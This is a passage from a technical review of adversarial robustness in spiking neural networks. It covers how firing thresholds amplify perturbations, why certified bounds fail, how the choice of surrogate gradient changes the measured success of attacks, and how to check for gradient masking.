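Most neurons are not at 0.995, so the average effect also matters. Suppose the potentials of 1,000 neurons are evenly spread between 0.2 and 1.2, so that 200 of them spike, and an attack raises every potential by 0.01. Ten more neurons now spike, and the average output rises by 0.01, as it would with ReLU neurons. But the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is 3.2 in the spiking layer, where ten outputs change by 1, and only 0.32 in the ReLU layer, where 1,000 outputs change by 0.01. Relative to the norm of the clean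 output, the change is 22 percent in the spiking layer and 1.3 percent in the ReLU layer.

At a single time step, the threshold makes a small perturbation larger on the measure Sharmin and colleagues chose. A shift of $\delta$ flips a share $\delta$ of the neurons, so the perturbation's norm grows with $\sqrt{\delta}$ instead of $\delta$. If a neuron in the next layer has weights of 0.05 with unrelated signs, its weighted input sum typically moves by 0.16 in the spiking network and by 0.016 in the conventional one. Averaging over many steps narrows this gap. The next layer does some of this averaging in its membrane potentials, but it must respond to spikes as they arrive.

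### Thresholds in conventional networks

Conventional networks also have thresholds when their activations are quantised, which engineers often do to save memory and energy. Each activation is rounded to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, which matches the number of possible spike counts (zero to seven) for a neuron that runs for seven time steps. One bit gives two levels, making the neuron a simple threshold unit. Because this unit has no membrane potential or time steps, it shows the effect of thresholds alone.

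Lin and colleagues found that rounding the outputs of hidden layers can enlarge small perturbations, though they had expected it to remove them, as it can when applied to the input image. They sent 128 CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions through the first layer of a trained network, then rounded the outputs to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative distance $D$ for small perturbation budgets but increased it for budgets above about 3/255. In a second network, $D$ grew from layer to layer, and faster with fewer bits. They call this the error amplification effect. The perturbation may be small enough for rounding to remove at the input, but a few layers later it is large enough to push activations into the next rounding level.

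Their remedy is to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. A penalty during training keeps the weight matrix close to orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the length of a vector. They compared the two kinds of training in a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a budget of 8/255 (accuracy in percent):

| Activations | Clean, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
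|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |

Without the penalty, every level of rounding made the network less robust. With it, rounding helped by up to 2.7 points, but the penalty alone added 9.8 points at full precision. Thresholds can evidently remove part of a perturbation if something else keeps it small. Even then, the protection was weak against ten steps of PGD with the same budget. A 1-bit network with the penalty classified 4 percent of images correctly, compared with 1 percent for a normally trained network.

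Binarised networks already had a reputation for robustness, and in 2017 Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed that they resist some attacks better. Lin and colleagues object that the improvement was not substantial and that the networks used random rounding, which disrupts gradient-based attacks. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) likewise questions how well gradient-based attacks work on quantised networks and calls for black-box tests.

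One such test overturned a 2018 result by Rakin and colleagues, who had reported that rounding activations after a tanh function made adversarially trained networks much more robust. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with 2-bit activations. Under white-box PGD, its accuracy was 71.0 percent, against 50.5 percent for the full-precision network. Under black-box attack, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the full-precision network reached 65.6 percent. A white-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker and should not do worse, so the 71.0 percent figure reflected gradient masking. A version with clipped ReLU activations showed neither masking nor a gain in robustness.

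Rounding the weights causes a related problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to rounding errors, and also traces the amplification layer by layer.

Quantised networks are an imperfect comparison for spiking networks because a quantised neuron discards its rounding error immediately, whereas a spiking neuron with a soft reset carries the remainder into the next time step. Carrying it over can make the rounding finer over time, but it doesn't remove the jump at the threshold.

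### Why there is no Lipschitz constant

The usual way to prove that perturbations stay small is through the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $k$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le k\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It caps the change in output per unit of change in input. The constant of a ReLU is 1, and that of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, its largest singular value. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a cap for the whole network, which is why the penalty of Lin and colleagues aims for a value of at most 1 in each layer.

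No constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change at a firing threshold. Raising a potential from 0.999 to the threshold of 1 changes the output by 1, which is 1,000 times the input change. Starting from 0.999999 makes the ratio a million, and it grows without limit as the starting potential approaches 1. Any valid bound therefore needs an extra term that remains when the input change shrinks to zero.

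Ding, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *SNN-RAT*, derive a bound of this kind. Spikes are 0 or 1, so the squared distance between two spike patterns is just the number of flips. If $F_{in}$ flips enter a layer of $N$ neurons, the number $F_{out}$ that leave it satisfies

$$F_{out} \le \frac{\Lambda^2}{V_{th}^2}\,F_{in} + \Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{N\,T(T+1)}{\lambda}\left[\frac{\gamma}{V_{th}} + \left(\frac{\gamma}{V_{th}}\right)^2\right]$$

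$\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which the weights can amplify a pattern of flips, and $\gamma$ depends on the largest weighted input a neuron can receive in one step. For 1,000 neurons, eight time steps, $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\gamma = V_{th}$, the extra term $\Gamma$ is about 145,000 flips, while the layer can produce at most 8,000 spikes in total.

The same happens in any layer where even one neuron can fire. To reach the threshold within $T$ steps, a neuron needs an input of at least $V_{th}/T$ in some step, so $\gamma/V_{th}$ is at least $1/T$ and $\Gamma$ is more than $N(T+1)$. $\Gamma$ alone therefore exceeds the $NT$ flips that are possible, so the theorem holds but can't certify a perturbation of any size.

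Ding, Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation of $\Gamma$ is very loose, and they use $\Lambda$ mainly as a quantity to reduce in training. They also prove that $\Lambda$ never exceeds the largest singular value, and suggest that this explains why people consider spiking networks more robust. The difference can be slight. For one neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, $\Lambda$ is 0.60 and the singular value is 0.63. More importantly, the comparison omits $\Gamma$, which contains the effect of the threshold.

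Wang and colleagues (2026) approximate the largest possible squared change in output by $\varepsilon^2$ times a constant, which they take from the linear maps for the firing patterns the attacker can reach. This approximation goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so it can't hold for an image that puts an influential neuron exactly at its threshold. It also leaves out the jumps between patterns, which cause all of the change under direct encoding.

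### Carrying intervals through the network

The certified training of Liang and colleagues uses a lower and an upper limit for every membrane potential instead of a single constant. A neuron cannot spike if its upper limit is below the threshold, and it must spike if its lower limit reaches the threshold. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may or may not spike.

An unstable neuron widens the limits in the next layer by the full weight of each connection. In the example above, if A is unstable, B's potential lies between 0.70 and 1.10 and C's between 0.90 and 1.20. That makes both unstable, so D's lies between 0.30 and 1.20. The limits also widen over time. After the step, B's true potential is either 0.70 or, if it spiked, 0, but the interval method records only that it lies between 0 and 1.

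A second, tighter method encloses the step function between two straight lines and uses them to bound the network's output in terms of its input. For B, whose range starts at 0.70, the upper line rises from 0 at a potential of 0.70 to 1 at the threshold. At a potential of 0.85, this line limits the output to half a spike, while the interval method allows a whole one.

Liang and colleagues trained networks to have favourable limits. They used only three time steps because the limits may become too loose with more. Even so, each round of training took 7.7 times as long as usual. On 300 handwritten digits, the strongest attack they tried raised the error rate from 0.3 to 50.7 percent for the ordinary convolutional network and from 4.0 to 13.0 percent for the specially trained network. On pictures of clothing, the same kind of training increased the error rate under the weakest attack from 19.7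 to 22.0 percent.

These are attack results, and Liang and colleagues state that they can't guarantee robustness for either type of input they studied. With rate encoding, the random sampling can produce any spike pattern. The guarantee for random encoding avoids this problem by bounding probabilities instead. With event data, the limits hold only for a specified set of entries that the attacker may alter, and there are too many possible sets to check. The method therefore does not certify robustness for any budget $\varepsilon$. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) still describes certified training for spiking networks as challenging.

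Direct encoding involves no sampling, so the same limits could in principle yield a guarantee for it. The simplest guarantee would require that no first-layer neuron flips. Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons with potentials evenly spread over a range of 1 around the threshold. The smallest margin is then typically about 0.00005. If each neuron has 1,024 inputs with weights of 0.05, the largest input change guaranteed to flip no neuron in one step is about 1/4,000 of a brightness level. A useful certificate therefore has to tolerate some flips, and each one loosens the limits in later layers.

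### Bounds in whole thresholds

The bounds of Moser and Lunglmayr do cover whole networks. They use the measure from the single-neuron analysis, the largest absolute value of the leaky running sum, which mathematicians call the Alexiewicz norm when there is no leak. If $d_{in}$ is the size of a perturbation on this measure, the change $d_{out}$ in a neuron's output satisfies

$$d_{out} \le c \left\lceil \frac{d_{in}}{V_{th}} \right\rceil V_{th}$$

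The brackets mean rounding up, so a perturbation of 0.01 thresholds counts as one threshold, and a perturbation of 1.01 thresholds counts as two. The factor $c$ is 1 without leak and between 2 and 3 with leak.

One can bound the disturbance at a network's output by multiplying by the absolute values of the weights and rounding up again at every layer. Moser and Lunglmayr simulate a three-layer network of six neurons. With their weights, an arbitrarily small disturbance of the first input gives an output bound of 3 thresholds without leak and at least 16 with leak. The simulated amplification was jagged, with sudden jumps as they varied the leak or the size of the disturbance.

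The bound does not depend on how many spikes the input contains, so a long run could in principle support a guarantee. In the six-neuron network without leak, an attack can change an output count by at most three spikes. If two such outputs competed, a lead of more than six spikes would be safe against a disturbance that small. (A perturbation that repeats at every step doesn't stay small on this measure, because its running sum keeps growing.)

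In larger networks the bound soon becomes useless. With 1,000 neurons per layer, weights of 0.05 and no leak, even the smallest disturbance gives a bound of 1 threshold after the first layer, 50 after the second and 2,500 after the third. For an image classifier of that size that runs for a few dozen steps, no lead in spike count could be large enough, so the bound can't certify the classification against even the smallest change to the image. Like the single-neuron bounds, the theorem doesn't cover networks with a hard reset.

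## Why spikes mislead gradient-based attacks

The available bounds can't certify a useful perturbation budget, so most evidence on whether spiking networks resist attack comes from trying attacks on them. Most of these attacks follow a gradient, but the true derivative of a spike is zero everywhere except at the threshold. A PGD attack using this derivative would leave the image unchanged, even if a change of 8/255 could easily alter the network's answer. The attacker therefore has to substitute a surrogate gradient, and the network's measured robustness depends on which one they choose.

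### Sharp and wide surrogates

The arctangent surrogate $g(u)$ given earlier illustrates the difficulty. The area under its curve stays at 1 however sharp $\alpha$ makes the peak. As $\alpha$ grows, the integral of the curve approaches the spike function itself, and in that sense a sharp surrogate is more accurate. In their 2025 paper on evaluation, Wang and colleagues measure the cost of sharpness by the share of the area that lies within a distance $x$ of the threshold:

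$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(u)\,du = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)$$

They call this the degree of gradient vanishing. When it is close to 1, almost nothing of the curve remains for neurons further than $x$ from the threshold. For two neurons with margins of 0.02 and 0.3, the formulas give:

| Sharpness $\alpha$ | Surrogate derivative at margin 0.02 | Surrogate derivative at margin 0.3 | Ratio | $G(0.3)$ |
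|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 7.17 | 0.11 | 64 | 0.93 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the derivatives affect the attack only through their ratio, which determines how much each neuron influences the direction in which a pixel moves. At $\alpha = 20$, the neuron with a margin of 0.3 has almost no influence, even if the budget is large enough to flip it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the two neurons have about equal influence, so an attacker who can shift potentials by only 0.05 wastes much of the budget on a neuron that won't flip. The best sharpness depends on how far the attacker can move each potential, which differs from neuron to neuron.

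Depth makes this worse, because the gradient along each path is a product of surrogate derivatives, one per layer. If two paths through ten neurons differ only in their margins, the path with margins of 0.02 contributes about 550 times as much to the gradient as the path with margins of 0.3 at $\alpha = 2$, and about $10^{18}$ times as much at $\alpha = 20$.

### From missing gradients to seven surrogates

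The first attackers mostly avoided differentiating the spike function. Marchisio and colleagues changed pixels by trial and error, while Sharmin and colleagues in 2019 also computed gradients on a conventional network with the same weights. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) retested such conversion-based gradients in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, using an undefended VGG11 with $\lambda = 0.5$. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 42.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images with these gradients and on over 99.9 percent with surrogate gradients.

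Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, faced two obstacles in developing attacks that change input spikes directly. First, the gradient is continuous, whereas an input spike can only appear or disappear. Their converter therefore samples from the gradient at random, with larger values more likely to be selected, keeps the sign, and discards impossible changes, such as adding a spike where there already is one. Second, the gradient was sometimes zero for the entire input, because their surrogate gradient was zero outside a window around the threshold. In that case the attack flips a limited number of input spikes at random and tries again from there.

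This attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on most of Liang and colleagues' benchmarks. They also found that networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a "trap" region where the attack made little progress, and that adjusting the firing threshold of the second-to-last layer let the attack escape. They still concluded that spiking networks are more robust than conventional ones.

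The choice of surrogate received its first broad test from Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*. They left each network's forward pass unchanged and swapped only the surrogate in the backward pass. The attack was APGD, and the success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly beforehand. For a directly trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, the seven surrogates gave these results:

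| Surrogate used in the attack | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6 |
| Complementary error function | 90.6 |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 |
| Rectangle | 75.1 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 |

A tester who picked the fast sigmoid would have reported that this network withstands more than 80 percent of attacks, although it withstands about 5 percent at most. No surrogate was best everywhere. The piecewise exponential was nearly useless against this network but was the strongest on ImageNet, where 100 percent of its attacks succeeded. Neftci and colleagues had inferred that training doesn't depend much on the surrogate's shape, but attack success evidently does.

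Attack success still depended on the choice of surrogate gradient after adversarial training. On a CIFAR-100 network trained with HIRE-SNN, which adds crafted noise to the input during training, success ranged from 26.2 to 95.9 percent, and the surrogate used to train the network reached 68.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, the training surrogate was the strongest, at 98.5 percent. An attacker should therefore include the training surrogate but not rely on it alone.

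One remedy is to attack every image using several surrogate gradients and count the image as robust only if every attack fails. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) uses such an ensemble and warns that testing only with the surrogate used in training can make spiking networks look more robust than conventional ones.

### Firing rates, timing and membrane potentials

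In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) computed gradients through firing rates instead of choosing a better curve for single spikes. They first checked that rates carry most of the information. When they randomly reordered each neuron's spikes in a VGG11 with $\lambda = 0.9$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.0 to 92.5 percent. Even on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, it fell only from 77.0 to 75.4 percent.

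A neuron's firing rate follows the staircase described earlier as its constant input increases, and this staircase is as hard to differentiate as a single spike. Bu and colleagues replace it with two straight lines. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $V_{th} = 1$, the first line has a slope of 0.2 and covers the silent zone up to an input of 0.1. The second has a slope of about 0.52 and continues to an input of 2. A tiny change in input has no effect in the silent zone, so the true slope there is zero, but the attacker can use the replacement slope to find which way to push a silent neuron to make it fire.

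With rate gradients, the success rate of FGSM on a ResNet17 rose from 84.2 to 92.9 percent. Further attacks targeted VGG11 networks with leak factors from 0.5 to 1 and a quantised conventional network. With ordinary surrogate gradients, the success rate on the spiking networks fluctuated around that on the conventional network. With rate gradients, it was higher at every leak factor and varied less, so some of the apparent effect of the leak came from the attack.

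Hao and colleagues point out that rates leave out spike timing, which matters because two neurons with the same average input can fire at different rates if their input spikes arrive in a different order. Their attack, HART, cuts the links between time steps in the backward computation, averages the gradient over time, and adjusts the width of a triangular surrogate. A wide triangle treats neurons with different spike timing alike, while a narrow one picks out those whose potentials come near the threshold at particular steps. On an adversarially trained VGG11, PGD succeeded on 74.4 percent of images with rate gradients, 78.6 percent with ordinary surrogate gradients and 83.5 percent with HART.

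Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who gets hold of a device with a trained network on it. The device doesn't store the surrogate, because only training needs it. They propose a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the membrane potentials in the network under attack:

$$g(V) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(V - V_{th} - 0.5\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

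Apart from the shift of $0.5\sigma$, this is the sensitivity given earlier for a noisy neuron's spike probability, so it is the exact derivative for a single neuron with that much noise but only an approximation for the noise-free neuron under attack. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so without the shift the attack would concentrate on neurons that aren't firing.

On an undefended ResNet18, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 52.4 percent of the time when it used the rectangular surrogate from training. Its success rate was 27.2 percent with a rectangle half as wide and 79.6 percent with the new surrogate. PGD with the new surrogate reached 100 percent on both this network and a spiking transformer for ImageNet.

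### An adaptive surrogate with adaptive steps

A width based on the spread of many potentials still treats neurons with different margins alike. Wang and colleagues instead give every neuron its own sharpness at every time step, separately for each image, and update it as the attack proceeds. Because $G$ is concave, its average over a neuron's distances from the threshold is at most its value at the average distance. The attacker can therefore choose a limit $A$ on the average degree of gradient vanishing and use the sharpest curve that respects it. For the arctangent, this gives

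$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{M + \gamma D}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}A\right)$$

$M$ is a running average of the neuron's distance from its threshold over the attack's iterations, and $D$ is a running average of how much that distance deviates from $M$. The term $\gamma D$ makes the curve a little wider when the distance varies.

With $A = 0.87$ and $D = 0$, a neuron that stays 0.3 from its threshold gets $\alpha \approx 10$ and, at that distance, a surrogate derivative of 0.21. A neuron that stays 0.02 away gets $\alpha \approx 154$ and a derivative of 3.2. The second neuron's derivative is 15 times as large because it is 15 times closer to its threshold. The attack therefore concentrates on neurons near the threshold, but the others still contribute to the gradient.

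They also changed how far each pixel moves per step. PGD moves every pixel by the full step size, even if its gradient keeps changing sign. Their optimiser, SA-PGD, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so a pixel with a consistent gradient moves by up to a full step and one with an erratic gradient moves less. The attack then clips each move to the step size and each pixel's total change to the perturbation budget.

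The main tests attack adversarially trained networks, using 100 iterations and a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the table below, the first success rate is for APGD with the training surrogate, and the second is for SA-PGD with the adaptive surrogate. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Clean, CIFAR10-DVS | Success, CIFAR10-DVS |
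|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.7 | 75.4 → 88.4 | 51.9 | 88.2 → 93.2 | 79.7 | 36.1 → 49.1 |
| With limits on the weights (SNN-RAT) | 80.0 | 70.8 → 86.4 | 55.4 | 83.3 → 89.6 | 82.5 | 35.2 → 44.6 |
| With a penalty for sparse gradients | 77.9 | 60.8 → 77.0 | 52.1 | 82.8 → 87.7 | 79.4 | 36.3 → 43.6 |
| TRADES | 81.1 | 66.3 → 79.6 | 57.1 | 84.3 → 89.2 | 76.6 | 34.2 → 36.8 |

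(TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs to a clean image and its attacked version.)

Wang and colleagues don't state whether the success rate covers all images or only those the network first classified correctly. In either case, the stronger attack removes about half of the apparent robustness in the top CIFAR-10 row. Robust accuracy falls from 24.6 to 11.6 percent if the rate covers all images, and from 19.4 to 9.1 percent if it covers only those first classified correctly.

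Much of the gain comes from tuning the surrogate. With SA-PGD, attack success on the first CIFAR-10 network was 75.1 percent with the triangular surrogate used in training, 81.1 percent with the best fixed triangle and 84.0 percent with the best fixed arctangent. Making the arctangent adaptive added the last 4.4 points. Adaptation also made the choice of curve less important: across five shapes, success ranged from 77.9 to 84.0 percent with fixed sharpness and from 86.8 to 89.5 percent with adaptive sharpness. SA-PGD helped little or not at all when the gradients were poor, and with the training surrogate it did slightly worse than APGD.

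The number of iterations mattered just as much. The loss rose faster at first with the training surrogate and with HART, and the adaptive surrogate overtook them only later. Rate gradients and the potential-dependent surrogate had beaten the training surrogate in their inventors' shorter tests, but at 100 iterations they fell behind it, with success rates of 63.9 and 69.3 percent on the first CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues report in their supplement that the loss under their attack began to level off only at around 1,000 iterations, so the 88.4 percent figure is probably still an underestimate.

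This also affects adversarial training, whose short PGD runs usually rely on the training surrogate. These runs train the network against much weaker attacks than those that now exist.

### Robust network or weak attack?

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other neuron types, numbers of time steps and encodings, always with standard adversarial training. The two success rates mean the same as before, and all figures are percentages.

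| Neuron, time steps and encoding | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Success, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF with the $(1-\lambda)$ factor, $T = 4$, direct | 78.7 | 75.4 → 88.4 | 51.9 | 88.2 → 93.2 |
| LIF without the factor, $T = 4$, direct | 79.7 | 71.9 → 82.4 | 51.0 | 86.8 → 89.6 |
| IF (no leak), $T = 4$, direct | 77.2 | 75.4 → 90.5 | 48.3 | 88.0 → 91.2 |
| Parallel spiking neuron, $T = 4$, direct | 77.4 | 78.5 → 98.6 | 48.5 | 90.4 → 98.8 |
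| LIF with the factor, $T = 8$, direct | 79.0 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 51.9 | 85.1 → 89.1 |
| LIF with the factor, $T = 4$, Poisson | 71.8 | 59.6 → 62.8 | 45.0 | 80.2 → 81.0 |

The parallel spiking neuron is the clearest example of a weak attack making a network look robust. It never resets, and its potential at each step is a learned mixture of the inputs from all time steps. HART, which relies on the dynamics of ordinary neurons, succeeded on only 44.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images with APGD, compared with 77.2 percent for the LIF network in the first row. A tester using only HART would have judged the parallel neuron much more robust than the LIF network, but under the adaptive surrogate it was the most vulnerable in the table.

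The choice of attack also reversed the apparent effect of depth. As residual networks grew from 19 to 43 layers, the success rate of APGD with the training surrogate fell from 75.4 to 72.8 percent, which made deeper networks look more robust, but the success rate of the new attack rose from 88.4 to 91.4 percent.

The two LIF variants differ only by a factor that trainable weights can absorb, yet their results on CIFAR-10 under the new attack are 6 points apart. That difference must come from training or from the attack, so a gap of this size between two neuron types is weak evidence that one is inherently more robust.

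Doubling the time steps to $T = 8$ lowered the stronger attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for the weaker attack. If bad gradients alone caused the difference between the two networks, the stronger attack would probably have narrowed it, so the eight-step network may really be somewhat more robust. But its gradients also pass through more time steps, so the attack may need more iterations. More steps gave no protection without adversarial training, as Hao and colleagues found that PGD with ordinary surrogate gradients succeeded on at least 99 percent of images at 4, 8 and 16 steps.

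The Poisson result is the hardest to interpret. If the success rate covers only images that the network first classified correctly, the Poisson network retains about 27 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three times as much as the directly encoded one, despite lower clean accuracy. Some of this robustness is plausible, given the sampling noise at $T = 4$. But the attack on the Poisson network ran for only 50 iterations and averaged the gradient over only 10 random encodings per iteration. HART also did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate here, with a success rate of 63.6 percent, so the adaptive attack clearly wasn't at its limit. The 27 percent is therefore an upper bound, and more samples and iterations could well lower it.

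### Checks for gradient masking

Researchers can often detect gradient masking by comparing two attacks when they know which should be stronger. If that attack does worse, its gradients are probably misleading.

PGD takes many steps, so it should beat single-step FGSM, and its success rate should rise with more steps until it levels off. But when Hao and colleagues attacked a VGG11 using conversion-based gradients, FGSM succeeded on 60.4 percent of images and PGD on 42.1 percent. Bu and colleagues found a smaller reversal on a Poisson-encoded network, where success with ordinary surrogate gradients was 55.0 percent for FGSM and 51.9 percent for PGD.

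A larger budget should also help an attacker, because it permits every change a smaller one does. An attacker whose budget is half the brightness range can turn any photograph uniform grey, so if a network still seems to resist, its gradients must be misleading the attack. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Xu and colleagues, increasing the budget fivefold to about 8/255 raised the success rate only from 17.8 to 19.7 percent with the fast sigmoid, but from 61.8 to 99.0 percent with the arctangent on the same network.

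Attacks that don't use gradients offer an independent test. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, using only its output scores. Lun and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained ResNet18 with a budget of 2/255. Square succeeded on 44.8 percent of images, PGD with their surrogate gradient on 10.7 percent and APGD on 21.6 percent, although a white-box attack should do at least as well as Square. On the undefended version, PGD reached 69.6 percent and Square only 29.8 percent. They attribute PGD's poor result on the defended network to adversarial training that used PGD with the same budget. This training seems to have worked partly by making harmful changes harder for PGD to find, instead of making the network resist them.

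Transferred attacks work on the same principle, as in the earlier black-box test of rounded activations. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) applies the idea to networks that learn without full backpropagation. Some of these networks send error signals back through random matrices, and attacks that use the same matrices can be ineffective. Computing surrogate gradients on a substitute network exposes weaknesses that those attacks may miss.

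If the network or its encoder is random, the attacker should average the gradient over many random draws, as Wu and colleagues did. The tester should check that adding more draws no longer changes the result.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) combines several of these checks. It runs FGSM, PGD and two versions of APGD with an ensemble of surrogates, then adds the Square attack with various query limits. But its PGD attacks mainly use 10 steps per surrogate, which is few given the later results. Even a longer list of attacks can leave gaps. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* that robustness tests typically average gradients over time, so they may miss weaknesses at particular time steps.

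### When a zero gradient is correct

A missing gradient can be correct, because a neuron may be so far from its threshold that no permitted change to the image can flip it. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that the neurons near the threshold set the upper limit on how strong an attack can be. Their training method moves neurons away from the threshold, which makes the gradient sparser, and they regard this as lowering the limit rather than hiding it.

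Whether a zero gradient correctly indicates that a neuron won't flip depends on the perturbation budget. The earlier neuron with 1,024 inputs and a margin of 0.3 flips in a single step only if the change reaches about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel. A zero gradient is therefore accurate for a budget of 1 level but misleading for a budget of 8, where the neuron is easy to flip. Evidence of sparser gradients is incomplete without the margins and the shifts that the budget allows.

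The rescaling of weights and thresholds described earlier is another test, because it changes neither the spikes nor the real robustness. But with a factor of 5 and a fixed arctangent surrogate of $\alpha = 2$, it increases the ratio between the derivatives at margins of 0.02 and 0.3 from 1.9 to 21. If a network's robust accuracy rises after rescaling, the increase is an artefact of the attack. The potential-dependent and adaptive surrogates largely avoid this problem because their widths grow with the potentials.

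The most direct test is to change the input and measure the effect. In their attack on event-camera data, Lun and colleagues use the gradient only to pick candidate entries, then flip each one and measure the change in the loss. On CIFAR10-DVS, this reduced the median number of altered entries from 450 to about 390. For photographs, a researcher could count how many spikes flip under the perturbations that a gradient-free attack finds. If many flip where the gradient was zero, the network is masking its gradients. If few flip and the network's answer rarely changes, the neurons are insensitive to those perturbations.

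On CIFAR-10, the sparse-gradient penalty in the first table from the 2025 paper lowered the attack success rate by 14.6 points under the weaker attack and by 11.4 points under the stronger one, which is designed to cope with vanishing gradients. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was about 5.5 points under both attacks. Since most of the benefit remained under the stronger attack, the penalty seems to make the networks less sensitive to perturbations. But that attack had not converged after 100 iterations, and these networks were not tested against a gradient-free attack such as Square.

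## Spiking and conventional networks compared under noise and attack

Misleading gradients can also distort comparisons between spiking and conventional networks. PGD uses exact gradients in a ReLU network but surrogate gradients in a spiking one, so running the same program on both doesn't make the attacks equally strong. Wang and colleagues (2025) call gradient-based tests of spiking networks unreliable for this reason. A fair comparison requires several attacks on each network, and several surrogates on the spiking one, with steps added until they no longer strengthen the attacks.

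The spiking and conventional networks should have the same layers and training data and receive the same input, including any noise from an encoder. The attack budget, measured in brightness levels, should also be the same. Accuracy on clean images should match because a poor classifier has less accuracy to lose. For example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" is right 10 percent of the time with or without an attack, so it appears perfectly robust when robustness is measured by lost accuracy.

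The comparison is also more useful if the attack budget leaves both networks some accuracy. If the attack defeats both on every image, both have zero accuracy, and only a smaller budget could reveal a difference between them.

### Random noise and corrupted images

Random noise is easier to test fairly because it requires no gradient, but the test still needs a conventional network for comparison. Marchisio and colleagues did not include one in their 2019 noise test. They added noise to handwritten digits and measured how accurately a spiking network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons classified them. With normally distributed noise, accuracy fell from 96.2 percent to 94.4 percent at a noise magnitude of 0.05, 77.1 percent at 0.1 and 33.3 percent at 0.2.

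These figures are hard to compare with results from other studies. Marchisio and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from 0 to 0.2 before turning them into spikes, but don't state whether they added the noise before or after scaling. A noise magnitude of 0.1 could therefore be either a tenth or half of the brightness range.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Training Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks From Scratch* adds Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the input of a conventional network, a converted spiking network and directly trained spiking networks. At high noise levels, the directly trained networks were more accurate than the conventional one, although they also lost a lot of accuracy. The converted network degraded considerably once the standard deviation passed 0.4, which is about 100 of 256 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The paper's own network, which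 normalises its inputs with a technique designed for spiking networks, did best at every noise level.

The paper attributes this to fewer time steps, citing the 2020 results of Sharmin and colleagues. Under rate encoding, fewer steps make the input noisier, so such a network in effect trains on noisy images. Marchisio and colleagues saw a small benefit from adding a little noise to the training images, and they note that conventional networks benefit from this too. A conventional network trained on equally noisy images would therefore be the better baseline.

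Spiking networks also vary widely in their robustness to noise. *Evolving Efficient Genetic Encoding for Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) tests two of them with Gaussian noise whose norm is half that of the image, or about 64 levels per pixel for a picture with a typical brightness of half the maximum. An earlier network lost 23 percent of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31 percent on CIFAR-100, while the paper's own network lost 6 and 14 percent. Whether a conventional network that lost 15 percent on CIFAR-10 would seem robust therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with.

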